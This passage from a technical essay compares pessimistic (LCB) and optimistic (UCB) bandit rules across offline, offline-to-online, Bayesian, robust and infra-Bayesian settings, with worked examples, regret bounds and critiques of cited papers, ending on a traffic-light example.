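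In this version of the rule, each arm keeps the highest lower bound it has ever had, so its bound never falls. This is valid as long as all the confidence intervals hold. The arm with the highest bound after the logged data stays in the lead, so apart from ties, the learner picks that arm forever.

### Choosing once from logged data

If the learner has a fixed set of logged data and makes a single choice, the lack of exploration costs nothing. There are no later rounds in which to use what it might learn. The case for the LCB rule here rests on a short chain of inequalities. Suppose all the intervals hold, and the rule picks some arm. Then

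mean of the chosen arm ≥ its lower bound ≥ the best arm's lower bound ≥ the best mean − 2 × (the best arm's radius).

The loss is therefore at most twice the radius of the best arm, however little the learner knows about the others. By a similar argument, the UCB rule loses at most twice the radius of the arm it picks. But the UCB rule favours arms with large radii, and with fixed data the learner can't shrink a radius by pulling the arm again. Suppose the best arm has 1,000 logged pulls and another has 10, so the radii of their 95% intervals are 0.043 and 0.429. If both intervals contain the true means, the LCB rule loses at most 0.086, but the UCB rule could pick the other arm and lose up to 0.86.

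The usual worst-case criterion does not distinguish the LCB rule from the UCB rule, despite this apparent advantage. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies every rule that picks the arm with the highest average reward after adding a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the arm's number of logged rewards. A negative multiple gives the LCB rule, a positive one gives the UCB rule, and zero gives the greedy rule. As long as the multiple is no larger than the usual confidence radius, every such rule has a worst-case loss of order 1/√n_min, up to logarithmic factors, where n_min is the size of the smallest sample. No rule can guarantee a better order. The LCB rule may pass over the arm with the smallest sample when it is the best one, and the UCB rule may pick that arm when it is a bad one.

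Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the rules case by case. The LCB rule does well if at least one good arm has plenty of data, while the UCB rule does well if, for some good arm, every worse arm has plenty of data. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one reward each. The paper's upper bound on the loss is then smaller for the LCB rule than for the UCB rule with probability at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%. With two arms, one of which has unlimited data, the guaranteed probability is only 1/2.

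Their simulations show the same pattern. On 100-armed problems, the LCB rule performed best when most of the data came from the best or tenth-best arm, and the UCB rule performed best when the data covered the poor arms but barely included the good ones. With two arms, each rule was best on half of the problems, but the LCB rule's share approached 100% as the number of arms grew. This share depends on how often each kind of dataset occurs. Data from a competent predecessor usually contain many pulls of good arms, which favours the LCB rule, while data from someone who has spent years testing bad options would favour the UCB rule.

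They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For two arms, they built a pair of mirror-image problems. A rule biased towards arm 1 does extremely well on one and somewhat worse on the other, and a rule biased towards arm 2 does the reverse. Both rules can still be minimax optimal, but no single rule can match both on the problems that favour them. The factor by which any rule falls short grows without limit as data accumulate. In ordinary online bandits, by contrast, a single algorithm can match Lai and Robbins's lower bound on every problem.

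To distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues divided the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean for someone who already knows which arm is best. By this measure, the LCB rule is optimal up to a factor of order √(log n), where n is the total amount of data, and the UCB and greedy rules can be arbitrarily worse. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the measure gives less weight to losses when the best arm has little data, which is exactly when the LCB rule's losses are large. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, not as proof that it is always right.

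### Starting from logged data and continuing to learn

Many learners start with logged data and then choose arms for more rounds. Sentenac and colleagues worked out how the two rules compare as the number of these rounds grows. In the table, m is the total number of logged rewards, m_min is the number from the least-sampled arm, and the entries are the orders of worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

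| Rule | One round | m rounds | T rounds, far more than m |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1/√m_min | √(Km) | √(KT) |
| LCB | 1/√m_min | m/√m_min | T/√m_min |

By this criterion the UCB rule is never worse, even for a single round. But someone replacing an existing system often wants to do at least as well as that system, so Sentenac and colleagues added a second benchmark, the average mean reward of the logged pulls. If all the logged data come from one arm, the LCB rule keeps pulling that arm and matches the benchmark exactly, while the UCB rule starts by trying all the others. In the worst case, the UCB rule falls short by at least √(KT)/10 for any horizon T up to Km rounds. With 20 arms and 2,000 rounds, that is a shortfall of at least 20.

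Their algorithm, OTO (for "offline to online"), switches between the two rules according to an exploration budget. In each round it works as follows:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper bound and the arm with the highest lower bound.
2. It adds up how far the exploratory pulls so far, and the one now under consideration, are sure to have exceeded a safe reward level. This level lies slightly below the highest lower bound in the logged data. The sum is negative if exploration has been costly.
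3. It adds a fixed credit for each earlier round in which it followed the LCB rule and for each round still to come.
4. If the total is positive, it pulls the arm with the highest upper bound. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest lower bound.

A parameter α sets the size of the credit. At α = 0 the algorithm is the LCB rule, and with a large α it behaves like the UCB rule. Future rounds count towards the budget, so a longer horizon allows more exploration, which comes at the start, when there is most time to use the results. If the horizon is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate of two rounds and doubles it each time the rounds reach it.

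Sentenac and colleagues proved that, when the horizon is known, OTO's shortfall against the logged average is at most (1 + α) times the bound for the LCB rule. OTO's regret against the best arm is at most a UCB-style bound plus a term proportional to 1/α.

One experiment compared OTO with the LCB and UCB rules on 20 arms, using 2,000 logged rewards, 200 from each of the first ten arms and none from the rest. In one problem the sampled arms had mean 0.5 and the others 0.25, and the LCB rule beat the UCB rule at both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In another, one unsampled arm had mean 0.75. The LCB rule never found it, but still had lower regret than the UCB rule after 200 rounds because the UCB rule was still exploring. By 2,000 rounds the UCB rule had much lower regret. OTO began by exploring in every case and switched to the LCB rule when its exploration budget ran out, except in the 2,000-round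 run of the second problem, where it did not need to switch.

At this scale, these simulations are better evidence for OTO than the theorem is. With the experiment's settings for 2,000 rounds, the theorem allows the learner to fall short of the logged average by about 0.51 per round. That average is only 0.5, so even a learner that earned nothing would satisfy the bound. The bound becomes informative only with much more logged data.

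Sentenac and colleagues also ran a test on mobile advertising records, in which each arm was a model for predicting clicks. A single model had chosen the advertisements in the logged data. When a better model was available, the LCB rule earned more over 3,000 rounds and the UCB rule earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better rule in both cases. Choosing the model with the best prediction score on the logged data did worst throughout, because the old model's choices had made those data unrepresentative.

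Chandak and colleagues extended the approach to linear bandits, where one pull gives information about every arm with similar features. The LCB rule can still miss a better arm, because identifying it may require knowing the weights of features that the chosen arms lack. Their main simulation had 100 arms with 20 features each, and the 100 logged rewards came from ten inferior arms. Regret under the LCB rule grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Their algorithm, LinOtO, followed the LCB rule closely at first and then explored, after which its regret levelled off. Unlike OTO, LinOtO does not count future rounds towards its exploration budget, so it can explore only after enough cautious choices have built that budget up. When the logged data included the best arm, the LCB rule had almost no regret, and exploration only increased it.

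### The objection from Bayesian regret

Even for a single choice from fixed data, the LCB rule can be a poor way to avoid regret. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024) assume that the learner has a probability distribution over the arms' means, given the data. They measure a choice by the level that its regret will not exceed with, for example, 90% probability.

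Suppose the learner knows that one arm's mean is 0.5 and believes a second arm's mean is normally distributed with mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.1. An LCB rule that subtracts two standard deviations scores the second arm at 0.49, so it picks the known arm, even though the second arm is better with probability 97%. The 90% upper bound on the loss is 0.32 for picking the known arm and 0 for picking the second, because the second arm has only a 3% chance of being worse.

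Petrik and colleagues prove a general version of this for one known arm and any number of uncertain ones. If the penalty for uncertainty is above a small threshold, the LCB rule has higher regret than the greedy rule, which has no penalty. Penalties in practice can be much larger than this threshold. For example, an existing algorithm they tested subtracts about 7.6 standard deviations with five features and a 90% confidence level. In their simulations, they found no penalty at which that algorithm beat the greedy rule. Their own algorithm, which chooses arms at random with probabilities that minimise an upper bound on the regret, usually did best.

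The disagreement is mostly about the objective. An uncertain arm may be worse than expected, which matters for a guaranteed reward, but it may also be better, which matters for regret. Petrik and colleagues accept that preferring low uncertainty makes sense if the aim is a guaranteed reward. Wald's rule and Savage's differ in the same way, but here the learner has probabilities. The result of Petrik and colleagues also requires a reasonable prior distribution, which a learner who uses credal sets may not have.

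### Lower bounds on rewards that may shift

The methods so far assume that the arms will behave as they did in the logged data. If conditions may change, a learner can also take the worst case over possible changes, then subtract a confidence radius to account for its limited data. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information (the context) before each choice.

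They allow the reward distribution to move a limited distance from the one that produced the data. The distance depends on how much probability must move, and between which rewards, to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if the distance is the amount of probability moved times the change in reward, a limit of 0.05 allows an arm's mean to fall from 0.5 to 0.45. They call 0.45 the robust reward. A separate limit applies to changes in how often each context occurs.

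The learner estimates each arm's robust reward, subtracts a radius that shrinks with the number of observations, and picks the arm with the highest result. With one context, two arms and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.26 after 100 observations of an arm and 0.026 after 10,000. If the estimates are accurate, the lower bound for this arm, whose robust reward is 0.45, rises from 0.19 to 0.42. More data can shrink the radius, which represents statistical uncertainty, and bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0.45. The remaining gap of 0.05 between 0.45 and 0.5 comes from ambiguity that more data can't reduce.

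Luong and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logged observations, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The data need to cover only the actions that the best robust policy would take, as in the ordinary case. But the data must include every context, because a rare context may be common in the worst case.

One test of the method used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin. The method learned a treatment policy from most of the countries, and the policy was evaluated on four others. Under this policy, an estimated 43.4% of patients would be alive and independent after six months, compared with 36.3% for the same pessimistic learner with no allowance for shifts. The 90% interval for the difference was 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points.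 The chosen reward budget lowers every treatment's estimated success rate by 0.05, which does not change their order, so most of the improvement probably comes from allowing for a different mix of patients.

On click data from a fashion website, the method had the highest estimated click rate in all three campaigns, but its lead over the closest competitor was small. In one campaign, the rates were 2.16% and 2.13%. For that test, Luong and colleagues tuned the size of the confidence penalty on separate data, after finding in simulations that the theoretical radius was at least 2.8 times as large as the errors that occurred 5% of the time. Their method chooses a policy once from fixed data and does not explore, so using it round by round could lead to the same lock-in as the ordinary LCB rule.

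Language-model developers face a similar problem when they choose responses using a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the context and the possible responses as the arms. It shows that an accurate estimate of the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt limits the loss, whether the learner picks greedily or pessimistically. Training on those differences removes errors that affect all the responses to a prompt equally, though for linear reward models it can make the estimates noisier.

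### Pessimism or short-sightedness

Two features of the LCB rule could explain why it stops exploring: it uses a pessimistic estimate of each arm's reward, and it ignores future rounds. The greedy rule also ignores future rounds but isn't pessimistic, and it too can permanently abandon a good arm, so ignoring future rounds is enough to cause the problem.

Pessimism alone can also stop a learner from exploring. Suppose a learner plans all its remaining T rounds together to maximise its worst-case expected total reward, where each arm's mean is fixed but can be anywhere in its interval. If every mean is at its lower bound, no plan has an expected total above T times the highest lower bound. Always pulling the arm with that bound guarantees at least this expected total, so the far-sighted learner makes the same choice as the short-sighted one. It accounts for what it could learn from trying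 another arm, but in its worst case no other arm has a higher mean.

The outcome changes if the learner must give good models some minimum probability. The Gittins index is the standard tool for valuing information in this setting, and it applies when later rewards count for less, for example when each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An arm's index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the learner can get by pulling only that arm and choosing when to stop. If the arms are independent, always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the total expected discounted reward.

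Suppose a new arm pays either 1 every time, with probability p, or 0 every time. The learner can try it once, continue forever if it pays 1, and stop if it pays 0. Continuing forever is worth 10 discounted rounds, so the index is

10p / (10p + 1 − p).

With p = 0.5, the index is 0.91, so the learner should try this arm even if another always gives a reward of 0.9 and this arm's expected reward in the first round is only 0.5.

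Suppose the learner knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst case is p = 0.1, which gives an index of 0.53. A pessimist who plans ahead will still choose the new arm over one that always pays 0.5, but a short-sighted pessimist compares 0.1 with 0.5 and never tries it. If p could be 0, the index would be 0 and even the pessimist who plans ahead would not try the new arm. The learner would also gain nothing from a trial if nature could reset the arm after every pull, because a reward of 1 would then give no information about the next round.

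Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, developed a general theory of such indices. They started from the apparent conflict between the UCB rule's optimism and the dislike of uncertainty in classical decision theory. They point out that the ordinary Gittins index usually behaves like an upper confidence bound, because an uncertain arm is worth more to someone who can stop pulling it. In their version, uncertainty about the probabilities lowers an arm's index, while the chance to learn raises it. In their numerical example, this strategy is optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others, and it compares well with existing bandit algorithms.

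With several arms, the worst case for one arm can depend on the state of all the others, so calculating each arm's index separately does not give the best worst-case plan. This problem does not arise with the ordinary index. Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that picking arms by their index is optimal in a weaker sense that they define for this purpose.

Another remedy is to limit what the worst case covers. Kosoy's algorithm assumes the most favourable hypothesis that the data allow, and takes the worst case only over nature's choices within that hypothesis.

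A learner can also leave exploration to someone else. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of plausible models of the world. They deliberately make the agent reluctant to explore so that it avoids actions with unprecedented and possibly disastrous results. In each round it can let a mentor, such as a human or an existing safe policy, choose the action, and learn from the result. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

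In the example with mean rewards of 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, a mentor who sometimes pulled arm 2 would supply the data that the LCB rule fails to collect. After enough of those pulls, arm 2's lower bound would rise above 0.5 and the agent would choose it without the mentor's help. If the mentor always pulled arm 1, the agent would keep pulling arm 1 too, because it is guaranteed only to match the mentor.

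## A worst-case agent tested on two small bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that takes the worst case over part of its uncertainty and averages over the rest, and tests it on two-armed bandits. The agent follows infra-Bayesianism, Diffractor and Vanessa's extension of credal sets to long sequences of decisions. It has no exploration bonus and no mentor, so any exploration has to come from its objective.

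### How the agent scores an arm

The agent stores a finite set of evaluators. An evaluator is a probability distribution over outcomes together with two numbers, a scale and an offset. It values an arm at

scale × expected reward + offset.

At the start the scale is 1 and the offset is 0, so this is the expected reward. If the agent has probabilities for several models, it averages the models into one evaluator. If it has no probabilities, which Aryal and colleagues call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps the models as separate evaluators and scores each arm by the lowest value among them. The agent can combine the two methods, for example by averaging over the models within each of two families and then taking the lower average. It picks the arm with the highest score and breaks ties at random.

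After each observation, the agent multiplies each evaluator's scale by the probability that the evaluator gave to that observation. It increases the offset by the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur, then renormalises the whole set. Without the scales, an evaluator that had predicted the data very badly would count as much in the minimum as one that had predicted them well. Within a single evaluator, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. To check this, Aryal and colleagues ran the agent with one evaluator on four ordinary bandits, alongside a Bayesian agent with the same uniform prior. With matched random seeds, the two agents had identical regret and made identical choices.

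### Arms whose probabilities change every round

In the first test, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and a mechanism unknown to the agent sets the probability of a 1 anew in every round. This probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, so the arms' worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.4. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round.

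Past rewards never change this choice, and Aryal and colleagues regard ignoring them as correct. That follows from the single hypothesis they gave the agent, which allows the full range in every round. With only two arms, though, ignoring them loses reward that the agent could have earned. An adversarial bandit algorithm would fall short of 0.4 per round by an amount that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and it would earn close to 0.7 per round if the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.4.

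The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one corner of the allowed region. Arm 2 is better in three of the four corners, so only an agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1. That agent can lose up to 0.5 per round compared with the better arm, when the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The worst-case agent has lower worst-case regret because it can lose at most 0.3 per round, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

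Aryal and colleagues concede that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also pick arm 2, since the average probabilities under that prior are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. As they say, the test illustrates that a Bayesian agent's behaviour depends on a prior that the intervals do not determine. But it is weak evidence that worst-case agents outperform Bayesian ones, because the losing Bayesian agent had to be certain of the one corner of the region that favours the wrong arm.

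The agent also does not minimise the regret used in the comparison. If the reward probabilities are set before the agent draws its arm, pulling arm 1 with probability 3/8 and arm 2 with probability 5/8 limits the expected loss to 0.1875 per round, well below 0.3. However, this lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.4 to 0.3625.

### A trap on the better-paying arm

The second bandit gives the agent something to learn. At the start of each run, one arm is randomly given a 0.7 probability of paying 1, and the other a 0.3 probability. The world is also either safe or risky for the whole run. In a safe world, the arms pay only 1 or 0, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally pays −1000 instead, which makes it much worse than the other arm on average.

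All the agents start with equal probabilities for the two orders of the arms. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the worst-case agent has none and takes the lower of the safe and risky averages. Some Bayesian agents are greedy, and others use Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its current probability and picks the best arm under that model. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world, including whether it is safe.

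| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
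| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When the Bayesian prior is right and most worlds are risky, the greedy Bayesian agent and the worst-case agent get the same results. When the prior is badly wrong, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate is about sixteen times as high. In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent has by far the highest median regret, which Aryal and colleagues present as the downside of its caution.

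### What the agent learned

The paper doesn't state the number of rounds or the probability of the −1000 reward, but the table implies both. Regret here is expected regret, so each pull of the wrong arm adds that arm's gap. In a safe world the gap is 0.4, so a regret of 40.0 corresponds to pulling the wrong arm for 100 rounds. Over 100 rounds, the highest regret in risky worlds, 960, gives a gap of 9.6 per pull. The trapped arm's mean must then be 0.3 − 9.6 = −9.3, which is 10 below its usual 0.7, so the −1000 reward has probability 0.01.

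A median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds therefore corresponds to 99 rounds with a loss of 0.4 each. In the typical run, the agent pulls the higher-reward arm once and the other arm 99 times. It identifies which arm gives more reward and uses that information to avoid it.

Let q be the agent's probability that a given arm is the better-paying one. The arm's expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4q if the world is safe and 0.3 − 9.6q if it is risky. The risky figure is never higher, so the agent in effect scores every arm at 0.3 − 9.6q and pulls the arm it considers less likely to pay well. The scales do not change this in a safe world, because rewards of 0 and 1 have almost the same probability in both kinds of world, and a hundred of them hardly separate the two evaluators.

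If the agent's first pull gives a 1, the probability that this arm is the better-paying one rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the agent switches to the other arm. If the pull gives a 0, the probability falls to 0.3 and the agent stays. The agent knows that one arm gives a 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, so an ordinary reward from either arm points to the right order with probability 0.7. Treating the balance of evidence as a random walk gives an average of about three pulls of the better-paying arm per run. In a risky world, that means about a 3% chance of a catastrophe, in line with the 0.040 in the table.

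The agent escapes the lock-in of the LCB rule because it learns about the neglected arm from the one it pulls. The trap bandit therefore does not test whether a worst-case agent explores enough to rank its arms. The agent needs to explore only to learn whether the world is safe, which only the better-paying arm can reveal, and it never finds out.

### How wrong the prior has to be

Once a greedy Bayesian has identified the better-paying arm, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10α, where α is the probability it assigns to the world being risky. It values the other arm at 0.3, so the two are equal at α = 0.04. Any greedy Bayesian whose α stays above 0.04 will avoid the better-paying arm, as the worst-case agent does. This includes one that starts by giving safe and risky worlds equal probability. The prior of 0.01 is below this threshold.

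An agent with that prior keeps pulling the better-paying arm until it gets a −1000, which shows that the world is risky and which arm has the trap. It then switches permanently to the other arm. Over 100 pulls, the chance of at least one −1000 is 0.63, close to the 0.650 in the table.

In risky worlds, then, the worst-case agent outperforms only Bayesian agents that give such worlds a prior probability below about 4%. Someone who had seen only safe worlds might well choose 1%. The worst-case agent doesn't need a prior, but it does need to know that risky worlds are possible and what happens in them. If its designer had left out the risky family, it would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as a Bayesian certain that the world was safe. Aryal and colleagues motivate the agent by the problem of environments outside an agent's set of models, but in the trap bandit the true model is always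 in the set, and the misspecified agents just give it too little weight.

The medians for mostly safe worlds also overstate how much regret caution adds on average, because they don't reflect the rare risky runs. In those runs, the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 has an expected regret of about 600. With them included, its average regret is roughly 7 per run, compared with 39 for the worst-case agent. By the same estimate, the worst-case agent has the lower average regret when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

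### Longer runs and linear regret

The ranking by worst-case regret depends on run length. In a risky world, the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior needs on average 100 pulls of the trapped arm to set off the trap, and then it stops pulling that arm. Its expected regret is therefore at most about 960, however long the run. In a safe world, the worst-case agent loses 0.4 in nearly every round, so its regret passes 960 after about 2,400 rounds. In longer runs, the worst-case agent has the higher worst-case regret.

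The worst-case agent maximises the lowest expected reward, and by that measure it stays ahead for any length of run. But its total lead never exceeds about 930, which is very little per round over a long run. If a catastrophe ended the run or did harm that later rewards could not make up for, catastrophe rates would matter more than total regret, and the worst-case agent's rate is much lower than that of the Bayesian with the wrong prior.

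Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The cause differs between the two bandits. In the one with changing probabilities, no learner can guarantee less than linear regret against someone who knows each round's probabilities in advance. Nature can draw the pair 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 5/8 and the pair 0.3 and 0.8 with probability 3/8, independently in each round. Whichever arm the learner pulls, it then earns an average of 0.1875 less per round than the better arm in that round. Always pulling arm 2 has no regret against the benchmark that Kosoy and Pathak use, the maximin value of 0.4.

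In the trap bandit, changing the benchmark to the maximin value removes the linear regret only if safe and risky worlds belong to the same hypothesis, so that nature may choose between them in every round. The maximin value is then 0.3, and the agent's maximin regret is at most about 30, from its few early pulls of the trapped arm. But each simulated world stays safe or risky for a whole run, so the uncertainty is statistical. About 300 pulls of the better-paying arm without a −1000 would be strong evidence of safety, since a trapped arm produces no −1000 in that many pulls only 5% of the time. If safe and risky are separate hypotheses, the maximin value in a safe world is 0.7, and the agent earns 0.4 less than that in almost every round. Its regret is then linear because it assumes the worst about something it could have learned by exploring.

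## Exploring with optimism about the model and pessimism within it

A learner can avoid the worst-case agent's linear regret by treating statistical uncertainty and irreducible ambiguity in opposite ways. It assumes the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow, then values each arm by its worst case under that hypothesis. If v_h(x) is the worst-case value of arm x under hypothesis h, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

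max over plausible h of v_h(x).

Replacing "max" with "min" gives a learner that is pessimistic about everything, which with confidence intervals is the LCB rule.

The optimism is the same as in the UCB rule, and the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) applies it to increasingly rich settings. In an ordinary bandit, the most favourable hypothesis fixes every arm's mean, so there is nothing left to be pessimistic about. With credal sets, the most favourable hypothesis still lets nature choose among several distributions in every round, and the learner assumes nature picks the one with the lowest expected reward.

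The steady arm has mean 0.5, and the variable arm's mean ranges either from 0.4 to 0.9 or from 0.6 to 0.9. The learner assumes the better range and pulls the variable arm, since that range guarantees 0.6. If the mean stays at 0.6 or more, the learner earns at least what it expected. If nature holds the mean at 0.4, the average reward falls below 0.6 by more than the confidence radius (set for 10,000 rounds) after about 460 pulls. The learner then discards the better range and switches to the steady arm. Each of those pulls fell 0.1 short of the true V* of 0.5, for a total regret of about 46. No other behaviour by nature causes more regret, because a higher mean takes longer to detect but loses less per pull.

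In the trap bandit, the same rule would behave much like the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky worlds: it would act as if the world were safe until it received a reward of −1000. Its regret stays bounded, but a low-regret guarantee does not protect against a catastrophe that later rewards can't make up for.

### Ordinary UCB already has low maximin regret

With finitely many arms, the principle needs no new algorithm. Let each hypothesis state a floor for every arm, meaning a value that the arm's mean never goes below, whatever nature does. The data contradict a floor only if the arm's average reward is more than one confidence radius below it. The highest floor that the data still allow is therefore

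average reward + √(2 ln T / N),

which is the ordinary UCB index.

The ordinary regret proof does not carry over, because it relies on each arm having a fixed mean. The concentration bound also needs a small change, since nature can now set each mean in response to earlier rewards. Kosoy uses the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which compares an arm's average reward with the average of the means that nature chose. The earlier derivation of the bound still works, because each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) whatever happened in earlier rounds.

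Let x* be an arm whose worst-case value is V*. Every pull of x* has a mean reward of at least V*, so after N pulls its average reward is below V* − √(2 ln T / N) with probability at most 1/T⁴. These probabilities sum to at most 1/T³ over all N up to T, so the index of x* stays at or above V* throughout with probability at least 1 − 1/T³.

Now consider the last time the rule pulls some arm i, which it has already pulled N times. The index of arm i must be at least as high as that of x*, and so

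average reward of arm i + √(2 ln T / N) ≥ V*.

Multiplying by N shows that those N pulls earned at least N × V* − √(2N ln T) in total. The arm's shortfall against V* is therefore at most √(2N ln T), plus at most 1 for the last pull. The sum of these square roots over all arms is largest when every arm has T/K pulls. Allowing for the small chance that the index of x* fails, the result is

maximin regret ≤ √(2KT ln T) + K + 1/T².

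For two arms this is 609 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.06 per round, and 7,436 over a million rounds, or 0.007 per round.

The proof needs a confidence bound for only one arm. The other arms' averages may not estimate anything stable, but they still record what the learner has earned. The ordinary proof counts pulls of inferior arms. This one counts reward instead, because pulling an arm with a poor worst case does no harm while nature keeps its rewards high. If nature holds the variable arm at 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and then drops it to 0.4 for another 5,000, UCB keeps pulling it for most of the second half but still earns about 6,500 in total, well above the benchmark of 5,000.

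Ordinary bandits are a special case, so no algorithm can have worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT). The extra logarithm comes from the algorithm rather than a loose proof. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB grows like √(T log T), on problems where the gap shrinks at the rate √(log T / T).

UCB gives no comparable guarantee in hindsight. Its choices are predictable, so with two arms, nature could assign a reward of 0 to the arm UCB is about to pull and 1 to the other. The learner would earn nothing, while always pulling the better arm would have earned at least T/2. Maximin regret is zero here because V* is 0 when nature has that much freedom.

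### Using an adversarial bandit algorithm

Algorithms designed for hindsight regret can also achieve the same rate. The standard one, Exp3, picks arms at random. After each pull, it divides the reward by the probability with which it chose that arm, and counts 0 for the others. The division compensates for the rounds in which it did not see an arm's reward, so each arm's estimated total is correct on average. Exp3 then gives each arm a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated total.

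Hindsight regret is never smaller than maximin regret, so any upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on the second. When nature moves after the learner, the arms that the learner did not pull have no rewards to compare with. But nature's policy specifies a distribution for every arm after every history, so we can fill in the missing rewards with what that policy would have produced. These rewards depend only on past rounds and not on the learner's current random draw, which is all that the analysis of Exp3 requires.

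*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this reduction to games. It uses Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3 that avoids Exp3's logarithmic factor, and bounds maximin regret by 8√(KT) + 2 for rewards between −1 and 1. The bound is half as large for rewards between 0 and 1. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that gives 567, slightly below the 609 for UCB.

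These bounds are too close to show which approach works better in practice. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020), by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, compares Exp3 with optimistic algorithms in games where the learner sees the opponent's move after each round. Its version of UCB keeps an upper bound for every pair of moves, so the algorithm's proven regret bound grows with the number of opponent moves, unlike the bounds for adversarial algorithms. Yet when the algorithms played against each other, the optimistic ones easily beat Exp3, which learned slowly and lost heavily in the meantime. Kosoy points out that no theorem in the paper explains the difference.

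When the learner can see nature's move, it can apply the principle to each move separately. Ito and colleagues' Maximin-UCB computes an upper bound for each combination of an arm and a move by nature, finds the lowest bound for each arm, and pulls the arm whose lowest bound is highest. In the example below, nature's move is the weather, and each entry shows an average reward and its confidence radius.

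| Arm | Dry | Wet | Lowest upper bound | Lowest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.45 | **0.35** |

Maximin-UCB pulls arm A. In dry weather, this earns about 0.70, well above the 0.50 on which the choice was based. In wet weather, it provides data on the most uncertain entry. A learner that used lower bounds would pull arm B and get no data on how arm A performs in wet weather.

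Whether the learner sees nature's moves can also affect how fast its regret grows. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, measures regret against the value of the game when both sides move at once. A learner that sees only its rewards cannot avoid regret of order √T by this measure, even if it knows the game comes from a fixed, finite list of games with two moves per side.

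### Why infinitely many arms need structure

Both bounds grow with √K, so they give no guarantee when the number of arms is infinite. UCB would try a new arm in every round. If the arms' rewards are unrelated, no algorithm can do better, because a single good arm could be anywhere among infinitely many bad ones.

Kosoy's traffic problem has infinitely many arms, because the city can set each light to any duration within a range. Rounding the durations would make the number finite but still far too large. If the city sets four durations, each between one and three minutes in ten-second steps, there are 13⁴ = 28,561 arms. With one choice a day and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound for Tsallis-INF stays above the largest possible regret for about 1,250 years.

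The solution is to assume that data about one arm is also evidence about the others, as in linear bandits, where the arms share weights. Kosoy makes the weaker assumption that the set of distributions available to nature depends on the arm in a regular way. Nature's choice within that set may still change abruptly between similar arms. For example, drivers might all switch roads once a red light exceeds some length, so that a tiny change in the settings greatly changes waiting times.

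### The traffic lights in detail

In Kosoy's simplified city, one road leads from a neighbourhood to the beach and another to the cinema. A main road crosses each of them at a junction with traffic lights. At the beach junction, beach drivers have a red light for a₁ minutes and then a green light for b₁ minutes, during which the main road has red. The corresponding durations at the cinema junction are a₂ and b₂. An arm consists of these four durations.

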